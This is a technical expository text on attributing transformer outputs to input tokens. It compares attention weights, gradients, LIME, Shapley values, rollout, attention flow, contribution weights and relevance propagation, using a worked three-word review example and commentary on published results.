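### The two parts of a gradient

A small change to one token's embedding $e_t$ affects the output in two ways. It changes the token's value vector, $v_t = W_v e_t$, and it changes the token's key, $k_t = W_k e_t$, which alters the head's attention weights. The query stays fixed because it comes from a different token.

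Along the value route, the attention weights stay fixed. The token's term in the sum is $\alpha_t\, w \cdot W_v e_t$, and its gradient with respect to $e_t$ is $\alpha_t W_v^\top w$.

Along the key route, suppose the token's raw score rises by a tiny amount $\delta$. The softmax raises its own weight by $\alpha_t(1-\alpha_t)\,\delta$ and lowers the weight of every other token $s$ by $\alpha_s\alpha_t\,\delta$. The output changes by $\delta$ times

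$$\alpha_t(1-\alpha_t)\,u_t - \sum_{s \neq t}\alpha_s\alpha_t\,u_s = \alpha_t\,(u_t - f).$$

A token with more attention pulls the average towards its own push, so what counts is the distance between its push and the current output. The raw score is $q \cdot W_k e_t/\sqrt d$, with gradient $W_k^\top q/\sqrt d$. Adding the two routes gives the first theorem of Lopardo and colleagues, here for one head:

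$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t\, W_v^\top w \;+\; \alpha_t\,(u_t - f)\,\frac{W_k^\top q}{\sqrt d}.$$

The first term points in the same direction for every token, and its length is proportional to the token's attention weight. The token's value vector does not appear in this term. The second term is zero for a token whose push equals the output.

Since $\alpha_t$ multiplies both terms, the length of the gradient is the attention weight times a factor that depends only on $u_t - f$. Suppose, for the three-word review, that the vectors $W_v^\top w$ and $W_k^\top q/\sqrt d$ are perpendicular and both have length 1. The gradients of "plot", "dull" and "charming" then have lengths 0.63, 0.59 and 0.34. The attention weights rank the words in the same order, with "plot" first even though it has no push. Lopardo and colleagues suggest that the shared factor $\alpha_t$ explains part of the correlation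 between averaged attention weights and some gradient scores, but they warn that this may not carry over to deeper models. Such a correlation is weak evidence that either score is faithful, because it can come from the shared factor.

Gradient times input behaves differently, because the dot product with the embedding brings the token's own push back in. With $s_t$ for the raw score, the formula reduces to

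$$e_t \cdot \nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t\,\bigl[\,u_t + s_t\,(u_t - f)\,\bigr].$$

The three raw scores were 1.79, 1.10 and 0, which gives attributions of +0.32 for "plot", −1.16 for "dull" and +0.30 for "charming". The signs are sensible, but the sizes change if we add 1 to all three raw scores, which has no effect on the prediction. A softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores, so the attention weights stay the same, as does the output for this review and for every shortened version of it. The attributions, however, become +0.50, −1.67 and +0.63. The original and shifted models differ only on embeddings that correspond to none of these words, but the gradient depends on those as well.

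### Removing a word

For methods that remove whole words, one formula covers the removal of a single word from the full text, whatever takes its place. Suppose the replacement has push $u'$, and the exponential of its raw score is a fraction $\rho$ of the softmax total for the original text. The total then changes by a factor of $1-\alpha_t+\rho$, and the effect of the original word, compared with the replacement, is

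$$f - f' = \frac{\alpha_t\,(u_t - f) \;-\; \rho\,(u' - f)}{1-\alpha_t+\rho}.$$

If a replacement keeps the word's share of attention but has a zero value vector, then $\rho = \alpha_t$ and $u' = 0$. The formula reduces to $\alpha_t u_t$, the weighted contribution, which is 0 for "plot", −0.6 for "dull" and +0.3 for "charming". The other attention weights stay fixed, so Shapley values and linear fits give the same three numbers. No single filler word could serve as this replacement, because its raw score would have to match that of whichever word it replaced. The replacement requires an intervention inside the model that sets the value vector to zero and leaves the key unchanged.

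If the word disappears altogether and the softmax rescales the remaining weights, then $\rho = 0$ and the effect is

$$f - f' = \frac{\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}\,(u_t - f).$$

For "plot" the formula gives 0.6/0.4 × (0 + 0.3), or +0.45, and it also gives the other two words their earlier leave-one-out scores. "Plot" dilutes the other words and raises the average, because its push of 0 is higher than the output of −0.3. If the output had been +0.3, the same word with the same push and attention would have scored −0.45, so a word with no push always counts against the verdict.

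Engineers trying to save memory have arrived at the same formula. A language model stores the key and value vectors of earlier tokens in the KV cache, and when the cache is full, it must delete some tokens. *CAOTE* (2025) ranks tokens by how much the attention output would change without them, and gives an example where considering the value vectors changes which token to delete. *DropKV* (2026) proves the formula for one token and for sets of tokens. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) concludes that a token is important only if it receives non-negligible attention and its value vector differs from the current attention output.

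The formula for groups, which *CommitKV* (2026) also derives, shows that the effects of deleting words separately can sum to much less than the effect of deleting them together. It replaces $\alpha_t$ with the group's total attention and $u_t$ with the group's average push. "Plot" and "dull" together hold 0.9 of the attention and have an average push of −0.67, so their joint effect is 9 × (−0.67 + 0.3), or −3.3. Their separate effects sum to only −0.28. Deleting both words leaves "charming" with all the attention and raises the output to +3.

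In this engineering work, the remaining weights can be either rescaled or left as they were. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) finds that rescaling can greatly reduce the number of tokens a model needs to keep, though the reduction varies by model. Rescaling helps when the deleted tokens have nearly the same average value vector as the ones that remain. It can also increase the error, as it does for "plot", where the change in output is 0 with the old weights and 0.45 with the rescaled ones. Deleting a word leaves the output unchanged if its push is zero when the weights are fixed, or if its push equals the output when they are rescaled.

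### A word that becomes slightly less present

Deleting a word is a drastic step, and the size of its effect depends partly on how much attention is left for the other words. A gentler measure multiplies the exponential of the word's raw score by a number $r$, which is 1 for the actual text and 0 if the word is gone. The output is then

$$f(r) = \frac{r\,\alpha_t u_t + (f - \alpha_t u_t)}{r\,\alpha_t + (1-\alpha_t)}, \qquad \frac{df}{dr}\bigg|_{r=1} = \alpha_t\,(u_t - f).$$

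This is the factor from the second part of the gradient. It comes to +0.18 for "plot", −0.51 for "dull" and +0.33 for "charming".

The effect of deleting a word is this sensitivity divided by $1-\alpha_t$. The two therefore always have the same sign, and they are nearly equal for words that get little attention, as most words in a long text must. But "plot" gets 60 per cent of the attention, so its deletion effect is two and a half times its sensitivity.

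| Score | plot | dull | charming | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Removed, attention share kept | 0 | −0.60 | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Slightly less present | +0.18 | −0.51 | +0.33 | 0 |
| Removed, shares rescaled | +0.45 | −0.73 | +0.37 | +0.09 |
| Gradient times input | +0.32 | −1.16 | +0.30 | −0.54 |

"Charming" matters more than "plot" by magnitude if the attention shares stay fixed, but less if they are rescaled. *A Shared Future-Attention Direction in Key Space for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) relates the size of a token's direct contribution to the effect of deleting it, and notes that the two can rank tokens differently, even within one head.

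### LIME on a long review

LIME removes many words at once, and the attention weights differ in every altered copy. Lopardo and colleagues start from a result that applies when LIME makes very many copies and uses a bandwidth wide enough that all copies count about equally. A word's score is then three times the difference between the average output over copies that keep that word and the mean of this average across all the words in the review.

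The difficulty lies in the softmax, whose denominator varies from copy to copy. In a long window with many tokens, however, replacing some of them changes the denominator by only a small fraction. Lopardo and colleagues therefore substitute a ratio of averages for the average of a ratio and bound the error. Their second theorem, for one head, is

$$\phi_j \approx \frac{3}{2}\,\bigl(\alpha_j u_j - \alpha_j^{\text{unk}} u_j^{\text{unk}}\bigr).$$

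Here $u_j^{\text{unk}}$ is the push of the unknown-word token in the position of word $j$, and $\alpha_j^{\text{unk}}$ is the attention that position would receive if every position held that token. LIME's score is about 3/2 times the difference between the word's weighted contribution and its replacement's. A word scores close to zero if its replacement would have contributed the same amount, so Lopardo and colleagues recommend choosing the replacement's embedding carefully.

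The theorem assumes that all words in the review are distinct and that the value vectors stay within fixed bounds. The exponentials of the raw scores must also lie between two fixed positive numbers, which prevents any one token from receiving most of the attention in a long window. The review must be much shorter than the window, with length $T = T_{\max}^{\varepsilon}$, where $T_{\max}$ is the length of the window and $\varepsilon$ is between 0 and 1.

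The error term in Lopardo and colleagues' conference paper is misprinted as $O\bigl(T_{\max}^{(2-\varepsilon)\vee 3/2}\bigr)$, where $\vee$ denotes the larger of two numbers. Such an error would grow with the window while the main term shrinks like $1/T_{\max}$, which would make the theorem vacuous. The proof in the appendix gives errors of order $T_{\max}^{-3/2}$ and $T_{\max}^{\varepsilon-2}$, so the printed exponent is missing a minus sign. Relative to the main term, these errors are of order $1/\sqrt{T_{\max}}$ and $T/T_{\max}$.

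Both ratios approach zero as the window grows, but $T/T_{\max}$ is not small in practice. One of the reviews that Lopardo and colleagues analyse has 99 tokens in a window of 256, a ratio of 0.39. At that length, support for the formula has to come from measurement.

Lopardo and colleagues compared the formula with the official LIME software on all 25,000 reviews in their test set, allowing repeated words. The L2 distance between the two lists of scores for a review averaged 0.808, with a standard deviation of 0.219, which they describe as a very good match. This distance combines the errors for all words in a review. The 99-token review has 71 distinct words, so a distance of 0.808 spread evenly would be an error of about 0.1 per word, while the scores plotted for that review lie between −1.5 and 1. That is accurate enough to identify the most influential words, but too rough to rank the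 many words with scores near zero.

### Two corrections to the LIME formula

The factor 3/2 appears to be a mistake. If the three-word review is placed in a window of 100 positions, and the other 97 are filled with a placeholder that has a raw score of 0 and no push, the attention weight of "dull" falls to 0.028 and its weighted contribution becomes −0.056. Replacing "dull" with the placeholder changes the output by between 0.056 and 0.059, whichever of the other two words are present. A linear fit must therefore give "dull" a score close to −0.06, but the formula gives −0.084.

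An independent check comes from Mardaoui and Garreau, who prove that LIME gives a word a score of exactly 1 if the model outputs only whether that word is present. The later proof has a factor of 3/2 instead of 1 because one step treats every number of removed words as equally likely among the copies that keep word $j$. Copies with fewer removals are more likely to keep it, and using the correct probabilities changes 3/2 to 1. The error multiplies all scores by the same number, so it doesn't change their signs or order.

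The formula also omits dilution, which can change both. Suppose every token in the window, including the placeholder, has a push of 1. The output is then 1 whatever LIME removes, so every word must score zero. But the formula gives "plot" a score of 1.5 × (0.056 − 0.01), or about 0.07, because it receives more attention than the placeholder would. The proof shows that replacing one word hardly changes any other token's contribution and sets these changes to zero, but there are $T_{\max}$ of them, and together they can be as large as the main term.

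The replacement formula above supplies what is missing. In a long window its denominator is close to 1, which leaves

$$\phi_j \approx \alpha_j\,(u_j - f) - \alpha_j^{\text{unk}}\,(u_j^{\text{unk}} - f).$$

Apart from the factor 3/2, this differs from the published formula by $f\,(\alpha_j - \alpha_j^{\text{unk}})$. The difference is negligible if the output is small in magnitude compared with the pushes, or if the word and its replacement receive about the same attention.

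Lopardo and colleagues conclude that LIME has an advantage because a word's attention weight drops out of its score if the word has no push. This is nearly true in the padded example, where replacing "plot" never changes the output by more than 0.003. It is false for the bare three-word review, where LIME with its default settings gave "plot" a score of −0.42.

Lopardo and colleagues also trained a classifier with six layers and six heads per layer, which reached 82 per cent accuracy. For the same 99-token review, they compared LIME's scores with the first layer's attention weights, averaged over its heads, and found a correlation of −0.424. They attribute the minus sign to the review being negative, since LIME gives negative scores to words that contribute to a negative prediction, while attention weights are never negative. With absolute values, the correlation was 0.672. They interpret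 this as a significant relationship, but the result comes from one review and one layer, and attention still accounts for less than half of the variation in the size of LIME's scores.

### When attention ranks words as attribution does

In *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*, Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) argue that attention weights and Shapley values measure different things. In a one-layer transformer, the pushes link the two, and how closely they agree depends on how much the pushes vary.

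If removed words keep their share of attention, the score is $\alpha_t u_t$. Attention ranks the words in the same order as the size of this score if all pushes are about equally strong. "Plot" has twice the attention of "dull", so it would still rank first if its push were more than half as strong as that of "dull". Because its push is zero, it ranks last.

If every token has the same push, the weighted contributions are exactly proportional to attention. Removing one word's contribution while holding the other weights fixed therefore changes the output in proportion to that word's attention, but deleting the word and letting the softmax rescale the remaining weights changes nothing. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) makes the same point about two tokens with identical value vectors, since moving attention from one to the other does not change the output.

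Under rescaling, attention matches the order of the scores if all pushes are about equally far from the output. Attention weights can exactly equal the sizes of the sensitivities only if half of the attention goes to words that raise the output and half to words that lower it. For example, attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 with pushes of +1, −1 and −1 give an output of 0 and sensitivities of +0.5, −0.3 and −0.2.

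Attention cannot match the signs, however. The sensitivities $\alpha_t(u_t - f)$ always sum to zero because $f$ is the weighted average of the pushes $u_t$. Unless the sensitivities are all zero, some are positive and others negative, and the effects of deletion have the same signs. Any one-layer, one-head model with nonzero sensitivities therefore gives some attention to words that count against its verdict. In the three-word review, "plot" and "charming" receive 70 per cent of the attention, although both make the negative review look more favourable.

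The order is wrong when pushes vary more than attention weights do, and especially when the most attended tokens have the weakest pushes, as with BERT's separator. Comparing heads by attention weight raises a related problem. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) illustrates it with a text that mentions the Eiffel Tower and a question whose answer is "Yuki". One head gives "Eiffel Tower" a weight of 0.30 but adds almost nothing in favour of "Yuki", while another gives it only 0.08 and adds 1.3.

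Gema and colleagues score each head by its weighted contributions to the correct answer, comparing what it adds from the relevant passage with what it adds from the rest of the text. They show that this reduces to a score based on attention alone if the effect of the value vectors is the same at every position, which is the equal-push condition again. To test the scores, they disabled the top-ranked heads in six language models and measured the overlap between the models' answers and the correct ones on a scale from 0 to 1.

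In Qwen3-8B, disabling the top 50 heads by weighted contribution reduced the overlap from 0.401 to 0.000. When Gema and colleagues ranked heads by attention weights instead and changed nothing else, disabling the top 50 reduced it to 0.148. Disabling random heads made little difference, so ranking by attention weights identified many of the right heads, though not all. The two rankings did about equally well on two other models. Attention weights did better on Gemma-3-27B, where the overlap after disabling 20 heads was 0.118, compared with 0.369 for weighted contributions. The weighted contributions in this test count only what a head adds directly to the final output. This assumption is more accurate for heads in late layers than for heads whose results pass through many further layers.

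## Following attention through many heads and layers

In a one-layer model, the vector at the position of "plot" comes only from the word "plot". A second layer works with vectors that the first layer has already mixed, so a weight of 0.6 on that position applies to a blend of words. BERT-base repeats the mixing in each of its twelve layers. Tracing a weight in a late layer back to words requires knowing how much of a word remains at its position and how much information bypasses attention.

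### How much of a word stays at its position

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, tracked how information from input tokens mixes in BERT-base, using 408 texts averaging 58 tokens. At each layer they took the gradient of each position's vector with respect to every input embedding, and measured each input token's share of the summed gradient lengths. After the first layer, the input token at the same position had a median share of only 30.6 per cent. This fell to 14.4 per cent after the sixth layer and 10.7 per cent after the last. In the last two layers, some other token had a larger share than the original one at 30 per cent of positions.

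Tokens can usually still be identified in the last layer. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map to recover a token's original embedding from its last-layer vector, then looked up the closest token in the same text. They found the right one 93 per cent of the time. So the column labels on a late-layer attention map are usually right, but most of the information a head collects from a position may have come from other tokens.

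Much of the information about a token that survives through the layers travels through the skip connections, which carry the token's vector past the heads unchanged. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of these connections in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*. They split the result of each attention step exactly into a part from the token's own vector and a part from all other tokens, then compared the lengths of the two parts. The relative lengths depend heavily on what the calculation includes.

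| Included in the calculation | Average share from other tokens in BERT-base |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% |
| Attention weights and value vectors | 85.2% |
| Attention weights, skip connection assumed to carry half | 48.6% |
| Attention weights, value vectors and actual skip connection | 22.3% |
| The same, plus layer normalisation | 18.8% |

Layer normalisation rescales each vector to a standard size. With every part of the attention step included, about four fifths of a vector passes through an average step unchanged, although the attention map alone suggests that almost all of it is new. In RoBERTa-base, a similar model, the new share averages 16.2 per cent. The share varies widely around the average, from 1.3 to 61.3 per cent in BERT-base. The averages exclude the small network that processes each token separately.

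The two sets of figures conflict less than they seem to. If a layer keeps 81 per cent of a vector, twelve layers keep about 8 per cent, not far from the 10.7 per cent that Brunner and colleagues found. This crude calculation does not explain the first layer, where their method shows 70 per cent mixing. Part of that gap probably arises because Brunner and colleagues add up a separate length for every other token, while Kobayashi and colleagues measure the length of the combined vector, in which opposing contributions cancel.

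### Different weights, same output

Brunner and colleagues also pointed out that different attention weights can produce the same output even within a single head. Suppose each value vector in the three-word review is a single number, so that only the pushes of 0, −2 and +3 matter. The weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give −0.6 + 0.3, which is −0.3. The weights 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 give −1.2 + 0.9, which is also −0.3, but they rank "dull" first instead of "plot".

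Brunner and colleagues call attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely. A head in BERT-base outputs 64 numbers, which are too few to determine the weights when there are more than 65 tokens, even though the weights must be non-negative and sum to 1. Infinitely many sets of weights then give exactly the same output, except in extreme cases where one token gets all the attention.

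To deal with this, they propose effective attention, which removes the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output. This part is the projection of the weights onto the null space of the value vectors, which contains all changes to the weights that leave the output the same. In BERT-base, effective attention equals ordinary attention for texts of up to 64 tokens and diverges from it as texts get longer. The large peak of attention on the separator in the middle layers disappears, which agrees with Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that the separator's value vectors are short in those layers.

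Effective attention is harder to interpret than this success suggests. In the one-number version of the review, the effective weights are 0 for "plot", +0.046 for "dull" and −0.069 for "charming". They reproduce the output of −0.3, and "plot" rightly drops out. But "charming" now has the largest weight in magnitude, and its minus sign turns a favourable word into a reason for the bad review. The projection finds the smallest weights that would give the same output, which are not the weights the head used. The distortion is extreme here because two of the three dimensions are null, compared with about half in BERT with 128 tokens.

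Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, found a gap in Brunner and colleagues' proof. Any alternative weights must be ones that some queries and keys could produce, and short key vectors limit the patterns a head can form across all its receiving tokens. The weights are therefore more identifiable than Brunner and colleagues thought, but they may still not be unique. To address this, Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest shorter key vectors or longer value vectors, and they report that such models classify text about as well as standard ones on ten datasets.

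For explanations, the proof matters because it undermines the inference that a head had to attend to the tokens it did in order to produce its output. Anyone with access to the model can still read the weights directly, without inferring them from the output.

### Rollout and flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced the two best-known ways to trace attention back to the input. Attention rollout averages the weights over the heads of each layer, assumes that the skip connection carries half of the information, and multiplies the layers together:

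$$\hat A^{(l)} = 0.5\,A^{(l)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad \text{rollout} = \hat A^{(L)} \cdots \hat A^{(2)} \hat A^{(1)} .$$

Here $A^{(l)}$ is the table of averaged weights in layer $l$, with one row per receiving token. $I$ is the identity matrix, and $L$ is the number of layers. The product sums the strengths of all routes from an input word to a final position, where a route's strength is the product of the weights along it.

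For a two-layer example, take the three words again and let the model read its verdict from the first position, where "plot" stands.

| Layer and receiving position | plot | dull | charming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, "plot" | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Layer 1, "dull" | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Layer 1, "charming" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Layer 2, "plot" | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Halving the last row and adding 0.5 for the skip connection gives 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The column for "dull" in the first layer becomes 0.40, 0.80 and 0.10. Information from "dull" can therefore reach the verdict through three positions, and its rollout score is 0.80 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.445. "Plot" gets 0.460 and "charming" 0.095. The second layer's weights alone had made "plot" look twice as important as "dull".

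The assumed half does a lot of work here:

| Share carried by the skip connection | plot | dull | charming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.140 | 0.680 | 0.180 |
| 50% (rollout) | 0.460 | 0.445 | 0.095 |
| 80% | 0.758 | 0.203 | 0.039 |

Kobayashi and colleagues measured a skip-connection share close to 80 per cent in BERT-base. When a realistic skip connection is added, "dull" falls from a clear first place to a distant second.

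Attention flow uses the same adjusted weights but treats them as the capacities of pipes, and computes how much could flow between the final position and an input word. A route's strength is now the capacity of its narrowest pipe, and routes that share a pipe must share its capacity. "Plot" can carry 0.55 through its own position, 0.10 through that of "dull" and 0.05 through that of "charming", for a total of 0.70. The other two words get 0.60 and 0.20. Flow is much slower to compute than rollout, because its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, while rollout's grows with the square.

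Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a six-layer model that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for instance, the model should rely on "key". They replaced each token in turn with the unknown-word token, recorded how the probability of the right answer changed, and compared the resulting ranking of tokens with the ranking from attention. In the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. Raw weights from the first layer did about as well, at 0.69, because each position there still represents its own word and rollout has little to correct.

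The gain did not carry over to sentiment. Abnar and Zuidema correlated the scores with gradients on 100 film-review sentences, using a small version of BERT, and found correlations of 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

Neither method uses value vectors or the model's output. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, point out that rollout gives the same map for every class, so a picture of a cat and a dog gets the same map for "cat" as for "dog". They also point out that rollout cannot distinguish evidence for an answer from evidence against it.

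In *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) describe a sentiment model that rated "John is a good killer." as 89 per cent negative. Adding a smiling emoji at the end changed the rating to 59 per cent positive. Flow gave "killer" the highest score among the ordinary tokens both times, and gave little to the emoji, even though the emoji had reversed the rating. The emoji stood out only when flow was computed for each head separately, because some heads attended only to it. The paper presents the example as a use for flow, but it also shows that combining heads can hide an influential token.

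### Any list of numbers is a Shapley value

In *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) argued that flow has a theoretical advantage. They set out to prove that attention flows are Shapley values if the players all come from one layer, and that attention weights cannot be Shapley values for any payoff function unless all tokens get equal attention. If they were right, flow would satisfy the axioms that make SHAP attractive.

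The claim that attention weights cannot be Shapley values is false as stated. Suppose three words have attention weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and define the payoff of any set of words as the sum of their weights. Each word then adds exactly its own weight to the payoff, whichever words were added before it. A word's Shapley value is its average effect over all orders, so here it equals the word's attention weight. The same construction works for any list of numbers, including random ones.

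The proof does not account for this because it uses only one payoff, the total attention that tokens give, and assumes that an absent token's attention goes to the others. The attention weights are indeed not Shapley values under those rules. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky make a similar claim about leave-one-out scores, but the plain sum is a counterexample there too, since removing a word subtracts exactly that word's term.

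Their positive result depends on the same kind of sum. They run the flow algorithm once on the whole network and define the payoff of a set of tokens as the total flow that passed through them in that run. Blocking a token then lowers the payoff by exactly that token's flow, because the payoff does not count flow that could be rerouted through other tokens.

Metzger and colleagues objected that tokens in one layer do compete for capacity in later layers. In their example, two tokens could each send 0.5 through a third that can pass on only 0.5 in total. One valid solution gives all of that capacity to the first token, although the two are interchangeable. They concluded that the construction may violate symmetry, but said Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had not defined their network precisely enough to be sure.

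The words in the review compete in the same way. Their separate flows of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.20 sum to 1.50, but the network can carry only 1. If we recalculate the most that each set of words can carry together and use that as the set's payoff, the Shapley values are 0.52, 0.39 and 0.09. These values rank the words in the same order as the separate flows but differ from them in size.

Metzger and colleagues avoid the conflict by computing a separate flow for each token and defining the payoff as the sum of those flows. They acknowledge that this makes the link to Shapley values trivial. They still find the flows useful, but they base this on examples, and the axioms provide no additional support.

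The scores explain the payoff, which here is an amount of attention, whereas in SHAP it is the model's own output. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that total flow does not reflect whether a prediction is correct, but say that it does reflect the model's confidence. Even this is doubtful. If the model reads its answer from a single position, that position's weights sum to 1, and rollout is one way to route all of that attention back to the input. The total flow is therefore 1 for every text, however confident the model is.

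Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, try to account for the model's output by multiplying each attention weight by the gradient of the predicted class with respect to that weight. They drop negative gradients and average the products over heads and layers. In the simplest of their three games, the payoff of a set of tokens is the sum of these averaged products for attention from the classification token. This payoff is also a plain sum, so each token's Shapley value is its own averaged product. Eggen and colleagues state that such values are faithful to the substitute payoff, and to the model only as far as the substitute matches it.

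### Putting the value vectors back

The simplest way to include value vectors is to measure the length of the vector a head adds for each token. Kobayashi and colleagues multiply each attention weight by the token's value vector, after the output matrix, and take the length of the result. This norm-weighted attention reduces the separator's apparent contribution. Across BERT's vocabulary, rarer words also had longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), while attention weights had almost no relation to frequency (0.06). BERT thus reduces the contribution of common words such as "the" through their vectors, which attention maps can't show. In a German-to-English translation model, the lengths also matched words with their translations more accurately than the weights did.

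Length says nothing about direction, however. Two long vectors that point opposite ways cancel each other, and both would score highly. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, add the missing factor:

$$c_t = \alpha_t \cdot \frac{\lVert \tilde v_t \rVert}{\lVert o \rVert} \cdot \cos(\tilde v_t, o).$$

Here $\tilde v_t$ is the token's value vector after the output matrix, $o$ is the combined output of all heads in the layer, and the cosine runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. The contribution weights of all tokens and heads sum to 1. Heads that add little to the layer's output count for little, which a simple average over heads cannot achieve. (Other methods learn from data how much each head should count.)

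In the one-number version of the review, the contribution weights are 0 for "plot", +2 for "dull" and −1 for "charming". A negative weight means that a token works against the layer's output. Because the output here is a single number, the token also works against the verdict. In a real layer, a token with a negative weight might not work against the verdict, since later layers may use little of the output vector.

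Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested the measure on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B), using school mathematics problems and educational web pages. They ranked tokens by raw attention, by attention times vector length, by that product divided by the length of the layer's output, and by the size of the contribution weight. They then set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero, layer by layer, and recorded the change in perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. On the mathematics problems, contribution weights did best at every removal rate in all four models, and raw attention did worst. Adding direction to the ranking brought the largest improvement.

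The test suits the measure fairly well because setting a value vector to zero removes exactly the quantity that the contribution weight is calculated from, while leaving the token's share of attention unchanged. It shows which vectors a layer depends on, which is different from showing the effect of deleting a word from the text.

In the main test, Cunningham and Muça Cirone also exempted attention sinks from removal, to focus on tokens with content. Sinks are tokens, usually including the first, that receive a great deal of attention but carry little meaning. The results without the exemption are reported separately. In those, removing the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse at once, while removing tokens by contribution weight led to a more gradual decline. They count this as a failure of attention weights, for wrongly ranking sinks as the most critical tokens. But in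 the main test, a ranking scores well if removing its top tokens does great damage. By that rule, the collapse counts in favour of attention weights, because the models could not do without the tokens they ranked highest.

### Attention sinks as stores and as suppressors

Outside these removal tests, attention and contribution diverge most sharply at the sinks. Cunningham and Muça Cirone report that the first token in LLaMA-3.1-8B receives 71 per cent of the attention on average but has a contribution weight of 14 per cent. They list identical figures for a smaller model, so one of the two rows may be a copying error. Across all tokens in the 8-billion-parameter model, attention weights account for 5.5 per cent of the variation in contribution weights. Without the first token, the figure rises to 45 per cent, and to 83 per cent once attention is multiplied by direction.

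Sinks probably also explain why Metzger and colleagues found that the first token had by far the largest flow in GPT-2 and a dialogue model, whatever the text. They suggested that the dialogue model had learned this from the short messages on Reddit, but GPT-2 behaves the same way and did not train on those conversations.

In the older account, a sink is a passive place to put unneeded attention, like BERT's separator token. When a head finds no relevant information, it attends to a token whose value vector is close to zero, which in effect switches the head off. Other researchers have described sinks as a kind of constant term, or as a way of slowing how fast tokens mix.

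Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that sinks actively suppress information. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first token's value vector points somewhat away from the others, with an average cosine of −0.2, while the other tokens have a cosine of about +0.2 with one another. Many small weights on those tokens would add up to a drift in their shared direction, and the sink's vector cancels some of it. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone gradually shrank this vector to zero in layers 2 to 30, perplexity rose steadily, which should not have happened if the vector contributed nothing.

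They also found that a head's output is shortest when the sink takes most of the attention but not all of it. This is weaker evidence than it looks that the sink's vector opposes the others, because the same pattern can occur without opposition. Suppose the average of the other tokens' vectors has a length of 1 and the sink's vector has a length of 0.2. If the two are at right angles, the output is shortest, at 0.196, when the sink takes 96 per cent of the attention. If they partly oppose each other, with a cosine of −0.4, the minimum is 0.167, at 90 per cent.

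The shrinking experiment is the better argument. It rules out a store that has no effect on the output, but it doesn't rule out a constant term, because a model trained with a small constant would also do worse without it. Both accounts can be partly true, perhaps in different heads.

A sink's attribution score depends on how one removes it. Setting its value vector to zero removes only a short vector. Deleting the token shifts its attention to other tokens, and the one-layer formula multiplies the effect by $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, which is about 2.4 for a token with 71 per cent of the attention. A sink can therefore have a very small contribution and a very large deletion score in the same head.

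### Passing relevance back through attention

Rollout starts from the attention weights and does not use the model's output. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output for one class and works backwards, assigning each neuron a share of that output as its relevance. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes the method's conservation principle, which keeps total relevance the same in every layer.

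Early versions of relevance propagation for transformers were incomplete. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used it to find which heads matter in translation, but did not trace relevance back to the input words. Other versions left out the small networks that process each token separately.

Chefer and colleagues extended the method to all layers and met two difficulties. First, each head multiplies attention weights by value vectors, and the standard rule gives each factor of a product the full relevance, so the total doubles. Second, a skip connection adds two terms that may nearly cancel. If they are +101 and −100, a relevance of 1 splits into +101 and −100, and further layers can inflate these numbers.

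Their solution rescales the two parts in proportion to the absolute values of their totals. The two factors of a product then get half each, and the skip connection's two terms get 0.502 and 0.498. This keeps the numbers small and the sum at 1, but it also gives a positive total to a term that had −100 and worked against the result.

For the final map, Chefer and colleagues take the relevance $R$ that arrives at each attention weight, multiply it by the gradient of the target class with respect to that weight, keep the positive products and average them over heads. They then multiply the layers as in rollout:

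$$\bar A^{(l)} = I + \operatorname{mean}_h\bigl(\nabla A^{(l)} \odot R^{(l)}\bigr)^{+} .$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two tables entry by entry, and the plus sign sets negative entries to zero. Unlike rollout, the result depends on the class.

The formula does not always separate support from opposition, though. In the earlier one-number review, with "bad review" as the target class, "dull" has a relevance of +1 and a gradient of +2, so its product is +2. "Charming" has a relevance of −0.5 and a gradient of −3, and because both are negative, their product is +1.5. The formula marks "charming" as strong support for "bad review", even though the word opposes that verdict. In a deep model, other rules affect the relevance before it reaches the attention weights, so the signs may not combine this way.

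Chefer and colleagues report that their method clearly outperforms earlier ones on images and text. Some of their tests remove parts of the image, which provides evidence about faithfulness. Others mainly measure plausibility, by comparing the maps with object outlines or with passages that people marked as decisive.

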